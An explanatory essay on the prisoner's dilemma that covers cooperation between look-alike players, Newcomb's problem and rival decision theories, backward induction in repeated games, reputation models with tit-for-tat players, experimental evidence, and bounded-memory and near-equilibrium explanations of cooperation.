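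The philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green examined that further claim in 1999. As Bonanno reports, they distinguish what a player considers possible from what the laws of nature allow. "We must choose alike" may mean only that Ann is certain the choices will match, although a mismatch is causally possible. Binmore's objection then applies, at least for anyone who thinks a rational player must consider everything her acts could cause. The phrase may instead mean that the laws of nature rule out a mismatch. Ann then has no mismatched outcomes to consider, and the argument is valid.

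The second reading seems to require a causal link between the players, which the game excludes, but Bicchieri and Green suggest that it might not require one. In quantum mechanics, the results of measurements on two distant particles can be correlated although neither measurement appears to cause the other's result. Bicchieri and Green think that two agents' choices could in principle be correlated in a similar way, though they accept that this interpretation may be controversial. Ordinary people who happen to think alike are not linked like this, so for them the argument needs a different defence.

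### The prisoner's dilemma as Newcomb's problem

Philosophers usually introduce evidential decision theory through Newcomb's problem. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take only the opaque box or take both. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because her choice can't change what is in the opaque box, and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box, because people who do so usually find the million.

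Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each player. He imagines a dilemma in which each player may defect by taking $1,000, and each gets $1,000,000 if and only if the other player doesn't defect. As in Newcomb's problem, each player's million depends on something that the player can't affect, but here it is the other player's choice instead of a prediction.

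Lewis then argues that this difference doesn't matter. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, provided that the million depends on a process that could be used to make one. One such process is to put a replica of the player in the same situation and see what it does. In the prisoner's dilemma, the other player is in the same situation and so counts as a replica, though perhaps a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Susan Hurley and José Luis Bermúdez disagree and hold that the two puzzles are significantly different.

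Lewis also points out that players may be alike because they are irrational in the same ways. The evidential argument therefore needs only a correlation between the choices, whatever its source, and not the first three steps of the symmetry argument. In the original case, Ann and Ben made the same mistake by coincidence. If Ann had known that they regularly made the same mistakes, she would have had evidence that Ben would choose as she did.

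### How alike the players must be

Let p be the probability that the other player makes the same choice as Ann, and suppose for now that it is the same whichever choice she makes. If she cooperates, she gets 2 points with probability p and nothing otherwise. If she defects, she gets 1 point with probability p and 3 otherwise. Her expected points are:

- Cooperating: 2p
- Defecting: p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p

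Under evidential decision theory, she should cooperate if 2p is greater than 3 − 2p, which means that p must be above 3/4.

| Probability of a match | Expected points from cooperating | Expected points from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| 75% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 2.0 |

The probability of a match often differs between the two choices, and then the average of the two probabilities has to be above 3/4 for cooperation to have the higher expected score. Suppose Ann meets a stranger who will cooperate with a probability of 90 per cent whatever she is like. The chance of a match is 90 per cent if she cooperates and 10 per cent if she defects. The average is 50 per cent, as it is for any opponent whose choice is independent of hers, however likely that opponent is to cooperate. She expects 1.8 points from cooperating and 2.8 from defecting.

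The threshold depends on the payoffs. In Lewis's version it is (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. The game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 has the same form, since defecting always adds 1 point and the other player's cooperation always adds 2, so r is 1/2 and the threshold is 3/4. With Lewis's sums, r is 0.001 and the threshold is only 0.5005. The other player then need only be slightly better than a coin toss as a guide to one's own choice, which is why Lewis thinks that the two decision theories conflict in ordinary life and not just in fantastic examples. In Hofstadter's game, the threshold is 5/7, or about 0.71.

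### What causal theorists answer

Lewis shows how little correlation the evidential argument needs, but he rejects the argument. He holds that a player should defect even if she is certain that the two will choose alike, because the other player will cooperate or not regardless of what she does, and she gets more by defecting in either case. If a friend of Ann's had seen the other player's sealed answer, the friend would want Ann to defect whatever the answer was.

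Evidential theorists reply that pairs of copies who reason as Lewis does get 1 point each, while pairs who reason evidentially get 2 each. Causal theorists accept this but deny that the scores show who chose well. In their view, the cooperators did better because their opponents cooperated, and each could still have gained another point by defecting.

The philosopher John Leslie (1991) thinks Lewis failed to follow his own points to their conclusion. He imagines a universe with an exact double of himself in its other half. If he throws a stone, his double throws one too, so he can make sure a bird dies over there by throwing a stone appropriately over here. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing". He admits that it isn't real causation but considers it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

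The disagreement is partly about which kind of "if" sentence someone should rely on when making up her mind. Everyone accepts "If I cooperate, my copy will cooperate," because copies choose alike. Causal theorists deny, and Leslie accepts, "If I were to cooperate instead of defecting, my copy would cooperate instead of defecting." Bonanno discusses the philosopher Keith DeRose's view that the first kind is right for deliberation, because the second suggests that the speaker has already more or less ruled the act out. If DeRose is right, a player who is still deciding may rely on the first sentence. Causal theorists would answer that it can be true regardless of what her act would cause.

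Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, offers another reason to cooperate with a copy. Under this theory, an agent should ask which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given everywhere that procedure is used. *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Heighn, quotes their example, which has the same payoffs as Lewis's. An agent and her twin know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations, and they choose in separate rooms without communicating. Because both choices come from one procedure, an agent who imagines it giving a different answer must imagine both choices changing. She should therefore cooperate. A causal theorist can object that the agent controls only what happens in her own room.

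Functional and evidential decision theory can disagree when a correlation doesn't come from shared reasoning. Suppose two strangers have drunk from the same jug, which may have contained a drug that makes people generous. If one cooperates, that is some evidence that the drug was there and that the other will cooperate too. A simple evidential theorist would count this in favour of cooperating, but a functional theorist would not, because the other stranger isn't using the same decision procedure.

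Even under causal decision theory, what an agent should do can depend on when she decides. If a scientist is going to copy Ann tonight, and Ann can commit now to how she will play tomorrow, she should commit to cooperating, because the commitment will cause both her and her copy to cooperate. If she can't commit, she and her copy should both defect tomorrow, though each will wish she had been able to commit the day before.

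### Copies, similar people and strangers

Ann makes no factual mistake if she expects an exact copy of herself to choose as she does. If she cooperates for that reason, only a causal theorist will say that her reasoning needs correcting, and correcting it in both copies would leave each with one point less. The copy also can't exploit her by following her reasoning, because any thought that led it to defect would lead her to defect too. This holds only while they remain alike in the ways that affect the choice.

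When the other player is merely similar to Ann, the result depends on how strongly their choices are correlated. If their choices match 80 per cent of the time, she averages 1.6 points by cooperating and 1.4 by defecting. If she believes the figure is 80 per cent when it is really 60, she will cooperate and average 1.2 points when she could have averaged 1.8 by defecting. General resemblance is weak evidence that two players will choose alike, as the Dennings' different answers suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that real twins cooperate more often than strangers do, but there is no sign that the symmetry argument is the reason.

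An opponent who understands how Ann reasons can exploit her by pretending to reason the same way. He could agree with every step of the symmetry argument, let her conclude that he will cooperate, and then defect, which would give him 3 points and her none. To prevent this, she would need to check how he really decides, which is hard with people but easier with computer programs that can read each other's code.

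If two strangers' choices are independent, Ann should defect under all three decision theories. A stranger who cooperates because of the symmetry argument is assuming a correlation without evidence, and learning this would remove the reason to cooperate. Strangers could still cooperate through what Bacharach and Sugden call team reasoning, in which a player asks what "we" should do and then does her part. Her goal is then the team's points rather than her own, so the choices don't need to be correlated. Senci explains that in Bacharach's version a player may cooperate even when she is certain that the other will defect. In the game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, cooperating would then raise the pair's total from 2 points to 3 but leave her with none. Sugden avoids this by requiring some assurance that the others are reasoning as a team too.

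The inference from "we are alike" to "I should cooperate" can therefore be an error between strangers but defensible between copies, even if the players reason in exactly the same steps. Whether it is sound depends on the decision theory and on whether the players have good evidence of a real correlation. A player can also miss a real correlation. In Bonanno's example, a player doesn't know that her opponent is a computer that receives her choice and copies it. She would get 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, but if she reasonably believes that the opponent will defect whatever she does, defecting is rational.

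## Repeated play under doubt about the other player's rationality

A player's opinion of her opponent matters more when the prisoner's dilemma repeats, because his later moves can depend on her earlier ones. Two sound players may do best by cooperating for most of a long game, even though both know when it will end, if one of them isn't quite sure that the other is rational.

### An early cooperative move

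Backward induction needs more certainty the further back it goes. In the last round of a ten-round game, Ann defects because it pays. To defect in round nine, she must also know that Ben will be rational in round ten. To defect in round eight, she must know that he knows that she will be rational in round ten. Each earlier round requires another level of knowledge, so a few levels cover only the last few rounds. Covering games of every length requires infinitely many levels, which game theorists call common knowledge of rationality.

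Suppose Ben starts a three-round game certain that Ann is rational and will always defect. He defects in round one, but Ann cooperates, so he has to give up one of his initial beliefs. He might decide that Ann is playing tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If so, she will defect in round two because he has just defected, but if he cooperates in round two, she will cooperate in round three, when he can defect. That would give him 0 and then 3 points, compared with 1 and 1 for defecting twice. If he thinks she is more likely to be playing tit-for-tat than to be planning to defect from now on, he will cooperate in round two.

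In fact Ann has foreseen all this, and she defects in rounds two and three. She gets 0, 3 and 1, a total of 4 points. She would have got 3 if both players had always defected. Her opening move was rational if she had good reason to expect Ben's reaction, and it worked because Ben believed a rational player would never make it.

Several critics pressed this difficulty from the late 1980s onwards. Rabinowicz (2000), in *Backward induction in games*, lists Philip Reny, Ken Binmore, Cristina Bicchieri, and Philip Pettit with Robert Sugden as the most notable. Pettit and Sugden object that players are not justified in assuming that they will still believe in one another's rationality later in the game. Bicchieri holds, in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge*, that common knowledge of rationality makes the theory of the game inconsistent at some point in the game. According to Binmore,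 in *Rationality and Backward Induction*, a rational player doesn't deviate because of what she estimates would happen if she did. But a deviation would be evidence that she was irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore it.

Ben might conclude that Ann is irrational. He might instead conclude, as *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out, that she doubts his rationality or thinks he doubts hers. Any of these conclusions undermines the backward induction argument. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, argues that departing from backward induction can then be rational, even if everyone believed in everyone's rationality when play began.

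Defenders of the backward induction argument have tried weaker assumptions. *Decision-making and the backward induction argument* reconstructs the case for constant defection by assuming not that players believe they will be rational in later rounds, but only that they don't believe they will be irrational. This assumption still fails for a player like Ben, who takes an early cooperative move as evidence of irrationality. *Inconsistencies in extensive games* (1996) replies to Bicchieri that a contradiction arises even from beliefs much weaker than common knowledge, and that the theory needs an account of how players revise their beliefs after a surprise.

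### Aumann's theorem

The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if rationality is common knowledge in a game of perfect information, play follows the path that backward induction predicts. In games of perfect information, players move one at a time and see every earlier move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma does not qualify because the players move simultaneously in each round, but a version in which they take turns does.

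The 1995 theorem assumes that players would choose rationally even at points they know the game will never reach, an assumption that drew much of the criticism. *On the Centipede Game* (Aumann, 1998) shows that the theorem's conclusion holds without this assumption in the much-discussed centipede game. The proof takes the last point that play could reach and shows that a rational player would have stopped the game just before it.

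A similar argument works for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that rationality is common knowledge but someone might still cooperate, and consider the last round in which this could happen. A player who cooperates in that round knows that both players will defect in every later round. By defecting from that round on, the player would gain a point immediately and lose nothing afterwards, since a constant defector gets at least 1 point in every round. Cooperating was therefore irrational, which contradicts the assumption that the players are rational. The argument does not require predicting how a player would react to a surprising move.

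This result is compatible with the three-round example because knowledge in Aumann's sense can't be false, whereas Ben was certain that Ann would defect and was wrong. Aumann stresses that his theorem requires absolute certainty, which is stronger than belief with probability 1. Brandenburger (2001) shows in *The Power of Paradox* that if the players have only ordinary probabilistic beliefs, a rational player can leave the predicted path even when the game starts with common belief in rationality. He also quotes Aumann's description of common knowledge of rationality as "an ideal condition that is rarely met in practice", where "ideal" is meant as in "ideal gas". The theorem therefore leaves open what sound players will do when they nearly meet this condition.

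### A small chance of tit-for-tat

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) gave the best-known answer in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*. In their main model, both players know that one of them, Ann, is sound. The other, Ben, is probably sound too, but Ann thinks there is a small probability q that he can play only tit-for-tat.

Even if Ben is sound, Ann can't rule out that he is a tit-for-tat player as long as he acts exactly like one. Once he does anything else, both know that he is sound, and they defect for the rest of the game. So he does better to imitate tit-for-tat while many rounds remain, and Ann does better to cooperate with him.

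Ann may have a reason to cooperate even if she expects no imitation. Suppose that Ben either plays tit-for-tat or always defects, and that the game lasts N rounds. Ann could play tit-for-tat until the last round and then defect, or she could defect throughout.

- If Ben plays tit-for-tat, the cooperative plan gives her 2 points in each of N − 1 rounds and 3 in the last, a total of 2N + 1. Constant defection gives her 3 points once and 1 point in every other round, a total of N + 2.
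- If Ben always defects, the cooperative plan gives her nothing in the first round and 1 point in each of the others, a total of N − 1. Constant defection gives her N.

The cooperative plan therefore gains N − 1 points with probability q and loses 1 point with probability 1 − q. Its average advantage is:

q(N − 1) − (1 − q) = qN − 1

This is positive when q is greater than 1/N.

| Rounds | Against tit-for-tat: cooperative plan | Against tit-for-tat: constant defection | Against a constant defector: cooperative plan | Against a constant defector: constant defection | Cooperative plan is better if q is above |
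|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 21 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 201 | 102 | 99 | 100 | 1% |

Ann gives up one point to find out whether Ben will cooperate, however long the game is, but her gain if he does grows with every round. In a game of 100 rounds, even a 2 per cent chance that he will cooperate makes the cooperative plan better.

The calculation compares only these two plans, and Ann may have a better one. She could open with defection and watch what Ben does. If he opens with cooperation, he must be a tit-for-tat player, so she cooperates from round two until the last round, when she defects. This plan gives her 2N points against tit-for-tat and N against a constant defector. In any game of three or more rounds, it beats constant defection however small q is. With ten rounds and a q of 5 per cent, she would average 10.5 points this way, 10.1 by always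 defecting and 9.6 with the cooperative plan. Even when q is below 1/N, therefore, sound players will not necessarily defect throughout.

A value above 1/N doesn't prove that two sound players will both follow the cooperative plan, either. If all sound players first defect in round ten of a ten-round game, Ann gets 21 points against a tit-for-tat player and 19 against a sound one. If she starts defecting in round nine instead, she gets 20 against either, which is better on average when q is below 1/2. Other sound players can work this out too, so the first defection will tend to move earlier, as it does in backward induction.

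But the possibility of meeting a tit-for-tat player stops the start of defection from moving all the way back to round one of a long game. Suppose sound players switch to constant defection when r rounds are left. Ann can join them or keep playing tit-for-tat until the last round. This is the same choice as before, in a game of r rounds, so she should wait if q is above 1/r. If q is 10 per cent, she does better to wait whenever the others switch more than ten rounds from the end. If sound players choose only when to switch, and q is small but the game is long, there is no single round at which they would all want to switch, so each has to keep the others uncertain about when defection will begin.

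### What happens in equilibrium

Kreps and colleagues' proof covers every strategy the players could use. In a sequential equilibrium, each player's strategy is the best available from every point in the game, given the other's strategy and the player's own beliefs, and players revise those beliefs by the rules of probability wherever possible. Kreps and colleagues show that in every sequential equilibrium, the number of rounds in which either player defects stays below a limit that depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the game.

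The proof starts from a minimum that Ann can guarantee herself. Suppose she cooperates until Ben first defects and then always defects. She gets 2 points a round from a tit-for-tat player, and with anyone else she scores at most 1 point less in total than if both had always defected. So for each remaining round, she can expect roughly q points more than mutual defection would give her. A tit-for-tat player never finishes more than 3 points behind the opponent, so a sound Ben who keeps imitating one can expect almost as much as Ann. If he reveals that he isn't one, he gains at most 2 points over mutual defection in that round and nothing afterwards, so imitation is worth more when enough rounds remain.

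With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a sound Ben is certain to copy tit-for-tat when more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain. If we exclude equilibria that are worse for both players than some other equilibrium, nobody defects when more than 8/q + 3 rounds remain. If q is 10 per cent, that threshold is 83 rounds, so a game of 1,000 rounds would have at least 917 rounds of mutual cooperation. In a ten-round game, the formula does not guarantee any cooperation. Kreps and colleagues acknowledge that their limits are loose. Even if Ann were certain that Ben played tit-for-tat (q = 1), the formula would allow up to eleven rounds with defection, although she would defect only in the last.

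Cooperation can continue even if Ann learns that Ben is sound, provided that he isn't sure she knows. He then keeps imitating tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts as if deceived because she also gains from the cooperation. Kreps and colleagues add a layer in which Ben knows that Ann has found him out, but Ann isn't sure that he knows. The result is the same with any number of layers, as long as Ben's soundness doesn't become common knowledge. Two sound players who each know that the other is sound can therefore cooperate until near the end of the game.

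Not every doubt has this effect. Kreps and colleagues also consider a player who suspects that the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If only one player suspects this, the only equilibrium is constant defection. If both do, there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate until the last few rounds, provided each expects the other to cooperate, but there are also equilibria without lasting cooperation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed that suitable doubts can support any level of cooperation. Because the theory allows so many outcomes, it is easier to use it to explain cooperation afterwards than to predict it.

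Players can also escape backward induction without doubting each other's rationality. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough, and players with limited memory, or who settle for nearly the best result, can cooperate too.

### How people play games of known length

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the 1982 model directly. Their players got 12 for defecting on a cooperator, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector. One group kept the same partner throughout each ten-round game, while another changed partners after every round and so couldn't build a reputation. People who kept the same partner cooperated more, especially in the early rounds.

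Two further groups knew they might be playing against a computer programmed to play tit-for-tat, with a chance of one in two for the first group and one in a thousand for the second. With these payoffs, playing tit-for-tat until the last round beats constant defection when the chance is above 4/31, or about 13 per cent, so the first group was well above the threshold and the second well below it. Players cooperated more when the chance was one in two, as the model implies, and Andreoni and Miller judged that the model predicted behaviour well.

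Players also bring their own expectations to the laboratory. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt studied a similar game in which one player decides whether to trust another, and they gave a few of the trusted players payoffs that made honesty worthwhile. The results fitted the reputation model if people also assumed that 17 per cent of those with an incentive to cheat would be honest anyway. When Camerer and Weigelt then gave every trusted player an incentive to cheat, behaviour still matched a prediction based on the same 17 per cent assumption. But when Jack Neral and John Ochs changed the payoffs in a game of this kind, behaviour changed in the opposite direction from the model's prediction.

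In an experiment published in 2015, Caleb Cox and colleagues tried to prevent players from imitating tit-for-tat players. Each session had ten people who moved first in every round and ten who moved second. They played five ten-round games against different opponents, then another five against new ones. Before the second set, some pairs saw each other's full record from the first set. In a comparison group, only the second movers saw their opponents' records. Players had not known in advance that anyone would see these records, so they had no reason to hide their intentions at the end of the earlier games. Someone who had betrayed opponents in those games could no longer pass for a tit-for-tat player to an opponent who saw the record.

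According to the 1982 model, cooperation should have collapsed when the second movers' records became known, but it continued at much the same level. First movers who had seldom cooperated in the first set tended to cooperate more in the second, even with opponents who had fairly uncooperative records. Cox and colleagues suggest that each player guesses how long the other will go on playing tit-for-tat, without checking whether the guess makes sense from the other's point of view. In their model, a player who thinks the other is equally likely to start defecting in any round will cooperate until the second-to-last round.

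John Kagel and Peter McGee had pairs of people play as teams and read the messages that teammates sent each other. The teams tried to guess when their opponents would defect so that they could defect one round earlier, but they didn't allow for opponents who were thinking the same way. Kagel and McGee found no sign that anyone was trying to pass for an irrational player. The reputation model predicts early cooperation followed by late defection, but people can apparently produce this pattern by taking only one step of backward induction.

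If people cooperate only because they haven't thought far enough, experience should make them defect earlier. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker found that it did among players who each played 25 ten-round games. Matthew Embrey, Guillaume Fréchette and Sevgi Yuksel reanalysed earlier experiments in 2018 and ran a new one with games of four and eight rounds and two sets of payoffs. With experience, people came to cooperate up to a chosen round, as long as the other player did too, and then defect. As they played more games, they slowly began to defect in earlier rounds.

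In a 2017 experiment by Andrew Mao and colleagues, 94 people played up to 400 ten-round games over 20 consecutive weekdays, long enough to test whether this process would ever finish. The first defection moved earlier in the games for about a week and then settled. About 40 per cent of players kept cooperating until their partner defected or the game was nearly over, even though this earned them fewer points. Mao and colleagues used a learning model to predict that a large enough minority of such players could stop the first defection from moving any earlier among the rest.

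If 40 per cent of opponents play tit-for-tat to the end and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player does better by waiting until the last round to defect than by joining the other defectors, provided they start with three or more rounds left. The outcome could be different if the share of tit-for-tat players were not fixed. In *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, Nachbar (1989) simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Defectors eventually wiped out cooperation, though some of it could survive for long periods first.

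### When the doubt disappears

The doubt that sustains cooperation in the 1982 model can be well supported even when the other player is in fact rational, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a false belief. If one opponent in ten plays tit-for-tat, Ann is right to assign a 10 per cent probability to meeting one, even if she then meets one of the other nine. The experiment by Mao and colleagues suggests that a much higher probability would sometimes be reasonable. If Ann assigned 10 per cent against all the evidence, her doubt would be an error, but it would support the same cooperation.

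Sound players can therefore cooperate because unsound players might exist, even if none is taking part. Kreps and colleagues note that their results also hold if the imitated player is sound but has unusual payoffs that make tit-for-tat the best strategy. Guttman's *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* puts rational players and tit-for-tat players in one evolutionary model, so that the uncertainty comes from the mix of players rather than being assumed.

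Telling Ann privately that Ben is sound wouldn't necessarily end the cooperation, because Ben might not know she had been told. Someone would have to announce publicly that both players are sound, so that each knew the other had heard. In a ten-round game, after that announcement, two players who would otherwise have cooperated until the last round would each get 10 points instead of 19.

An opponent who understands Ann's reasoning can exploit her only to a limited extent. If she plays tit-for-tat for all ten rounds and he defects only in the last, he gets 21 points and she gets 18, still 8 more than she would get from mutual defection. If he defects throughout, she loses the first round, defects from then on and ends with 9 points to his 12.

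## Players who cannot count the rounds or who settle for nearly the best

Backward induction starts from the last round, so it only helps a player who can tell when the last round has come. Players whose memory is too small to keep count can cooperate throughout a game of known length, even if neither doubts that the other is rational. So can players who can count but don't think one more point is worth the trouble.

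### Players as small machines

Game theorists often represent a player with limited memory as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, each of which has an assigned move. After each round, the machine's next state depends only on its current state and the opponent's latest move, so its state is its only record of earlier rounds. The player chooses a machine before the game starts, and the machine then plays every round.

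Tit-for-tat is a machine with two states:

| State | Move | Next state if the opponent cooperates | Next state if the opponent defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (start) | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Defect | 1 | 2 |

Suppose that Ben uses this machine and the payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each time Ann defects before the last round, she gains 1 point at once and loses 2 in the next round, when Ben defects in return. If she defects in the last round, she gains a point and loses nothing afterwards. Over N rounds, her score is therefore:

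2N − (her defections before the last round) + (1 if she defects in the last round)

She can get more than 2N only by cooperating in the first N − 1 rounds and then defecting.

A machine needs N states to cooperate with tit-for-tat until round N and then defect. As long as the machine cooperates, tit-for-tat cooperates too, so the machine receives the same input every round. If it has fewer than N states, it must return to an earlier state by round N and then repeat the same loop, so its state in round N is one it has already been in. If it defects in round N, it has therefore also defected before, and it scores at most 2N.

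If neither player can have more than N − 1 states, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself, so two players who use it are in a Nash equilibrium. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, credits this result to the game theorist Abraham Neyman. Aaronson explains that backward induction fails here because it relies on intermediate strategies that neither player can carry out. Each player needs at least two states, because a one-state machine can only always cooperate or always defect, and always defecting is better against either.

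The table shows some of the ways to play five rounds against tit-for-tat, with C for cooperating and D for defecting.

| Moves | Points in each round | Total | States needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 1 |
| C C C C D | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 11 | 5 |
| C C C D D | 2, 2, 2, 3, 1 | 10 | 4 |
| C C D D D | 2, 2, 3, 1, 1 | 9 | 3 |
| C D C C D | 2, 3, 0, 2, 3 | 10 | 2 |
| D D D D D | 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 1 |

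A player limited to four states can score at most 10 points. But several machines tie with tit-for-tat, including a two-state machine that defects in rounds two and five, so a player could switch to one of them without losing anything. The ties that involve defection depend on the payoffs. With Aaronson's payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, an early defection loses a net 2 points and a last-round defection still gains only 1, so any machine with fewer than five states that defects does worse than tit-for-tat. Constant defection by both players remains an equilibrium under either set of payoffs, however small the machines are.

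### Much larger machines

Almost any computer can count to the end of a game. Once both players' machines can have as many states as the game has rounds, no pair of fixed machines sustains cooperation, because whoever cooperates last could do better by making the same moves up to that round and defecting from then on. But Neyman proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) that players who choose their machines at random can still sustain cooperation, even when the limits on the machines' size are very large.

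Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states the theorem in terms of a whole number k. If the game is long enough and each player's limit on machine states lies between the kth root and the kth power of the number of rounds, there is an equilibrium in which the players average within 1/k of the payoff from steady cooperation. When k is 10, for example, they average within 0.1 of the usual 2 points, and their machines can have up to N¹⁰ states in a game of N rounds.

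The method gives the machines so much else to remember that they have no states left for counting. Rubinstein illustrates it with a simpler game that ends at the first defection. Each machine starts by sending a random message and must then keep repeating the message it receives from the other. If it repeats the wrong one, the other machine stops cooperating. Suppose a machine has 102 states and must be ready for 100 different messages, each of which takes up one state. To count to the end of a ten-round game after one of these messages, it would need about nine states for that message alone, so it could no longer answer roughly nine of the others. The player would gain a little one time in a hundred and lose a lot several times as often.

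Neyman's players have no separate channel for messages, so they encode them in cooperative and uncooperative moves at the start of the game. Seven rounds are enough for 100 messages. Rubinstein finds this use of moves artificial. According to *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, cooperation that depends on exhausting the machines' capacity will also collapse if there is noise. Halpern and Pass (2014) add in *Algorithmic Rationality* that such complicated strategies do not satisfactorily explain why people cooperate.

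Neyman (1998), in *Finitely repeated games with finite automata*, extended the result to still larger machines. In a two-player game, limiting one player's machine is enough, and the limit can grow with the length of the game at any rate slower than exponential. In a long enough prisoner's dilemma, almost any feasible pair of average scores can arise in equilibrium as long as neither player averages less than 1, so limited memory makes cooperation possible but does not make it the expected result.

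Players with exponentially large machines are in effect unlimited and must defect throughout. A machine with a separate state for every sequence of moves that the opponent could have made so far can carry out any strategy. This takes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 states for ten rounds and about 10³⁰ for 100 rounds. Counting the rounds of a 100-round game takes only 100 states, but Neyman's theorems concern limits that can be far higher.

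### When memory has a price

Players with enough memory might still prefer to use as little as possible, because complicated plans are harder to learn and more likely to break down. In 1986 Rubinstein studied such players in a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed end. They care about their points and also want as few states as possible.

Two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium under these conditions. They always cooperate with each other, so neither machine ever enters the state in which it defects. Ann can switch to a machine that always cooperates, which has one fewer state, and her score stays the same. But then she no longer punishes defection, so Ben can do better by always defecting.

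Players who care about saving states can keep a threat only if they use it. Suppose that each machine defects in the first two rounds, then cooperates until the other defects, when it goes back to the start. Each player needs the defecting states for the first two rounds, so neither can drop them. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player who breaks off the cooperation gets 3, 1 and 1 in the next three rounds instead of 2, 2 and 2. That is worse for anyone who values a point in the next round at more than about 0.62 of a point now. If the players also care only slightly about saving states, the two machines are in equilibrium.

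This solution fails if the players can change machines during the game, since they would discard the opening states once the opening was over. Rubinstein shows that no equilibrium then includes mutual cooperation. The players either always defect or take turns exploiting each other.

Halpern and Pass reach a more favourable result by treating memory differently. In their model, each machine sees the opponent's last move before choosing its own, so tit-for-tat needs no memory and a player saves no memory by dropping its threat to retaliate. Counting the rounds does need memory, and any machine that uses memory incurs a fixed penalty. The payoffs are 5, 3, −3 and −5, so defecting on a cooperator in the last round gains 2 points. Each round's points are worth δ times those of the round before, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. In a game of N rounds, where N is greater than 2, two tit-for-tat players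 are in equilibrium if the penalty for using memory is at least 2δᴺ, the discounted value of the last-round gain.

If δ is 0.95, a charge of about 0.012 points deters counting in a 100-round game, but a ten-round game needs a charge of about 1.2. Any charge, however small, will deter counting if the game is long enough, because discounting shrinks the last-round gain as the game gets longer. Without discounting, Halpern and Pass need the charge for memory to grow without limit as the number of rounds increases.

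They suggest an experiment to test whether keeping track of the rounds takes effort, in which players would see a counter showing how many remain. A change in behaviour would suggest that it does. Competitive swimmers use counters to keep track of their remaining laps. But memory can't be the whole explanation for human cooperation, since people also cooperate in ten-round games, which are short enough for them to count. Rubinstein doubts that people would defect immediately even if they had all the time and skill they needed to analyse the game.

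### Settling for nearly the best

In 1980, the economist Roy Radner instead modeled players who can count the rounds and work out their best reply, but who settle for any result within a small margin, ε, of the best available. A pair of strategies is called an ε-equilibrium, or near-equilibrium, if neither player could gain more than ε by switching.

Two tit-for-tat players get 2N points each over N rounds, and the best reply to tit-for-tat gets 2N + 1. Each player therefore misses one point in the whole game, or 1/N points per round, which is 0.01 in a game of 100 rounds. Players who don't mind missing that much can cooperate in every round, including the last.

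Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003), in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*, object to judging the loss from the start of the game. In their example, players discount later points, so a last-round gain looks tiny in advance. If points lose 5 per cent of their value each round, a point in round 100 is worth only about 0.006 in round one. But a player who has reached round 100 is choosing between 2 points and 3, so the gain is a full point.

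Mailath and colleagues propose that each player's strategy should be within the margin of the best available at every stage, with the gain from a deviation measured when the player would make it. Cooperation then unravels from the last round back for any margin below one point, at least if the players don't randomise. They prefer this test because economists can rarely be sure of the exact payoffs and want to know what could happen if they were slightly different. A strategy that passes the test without randomising would be an exact equilibrium in some game with nearly the same payoffs. Cooperating in the last round gives up a whole point, and no slight change in the payoffs would make that sensible.

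Radner had also considered a version in which players judge their choices during the game by their average score over the remaining rounds. As Mailath and colleagues acknowledge, this still allows a long period of cooperation. Suppose the margin is 0.1 points per round and the game has 100 rounds. Two players could cooperate through round 91 and then defect, each threatening to defect earlier if the other did. Defecting in round 91 would gain a player one point over the ten remaining rounds, an average of exactly 0.1, which does not exceed the margin. With only nine rounds left, the average gain would exceed it. Each player gets 191 points, compared with 100 from constant defection.

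Conlon (1996) found in *Cooperation for pennies* that very small margins can support full cooperation until very near the end of smooth games, in which payoffs change gradually with the players' actions. The exact size of the margin has little effect on how the players behave.

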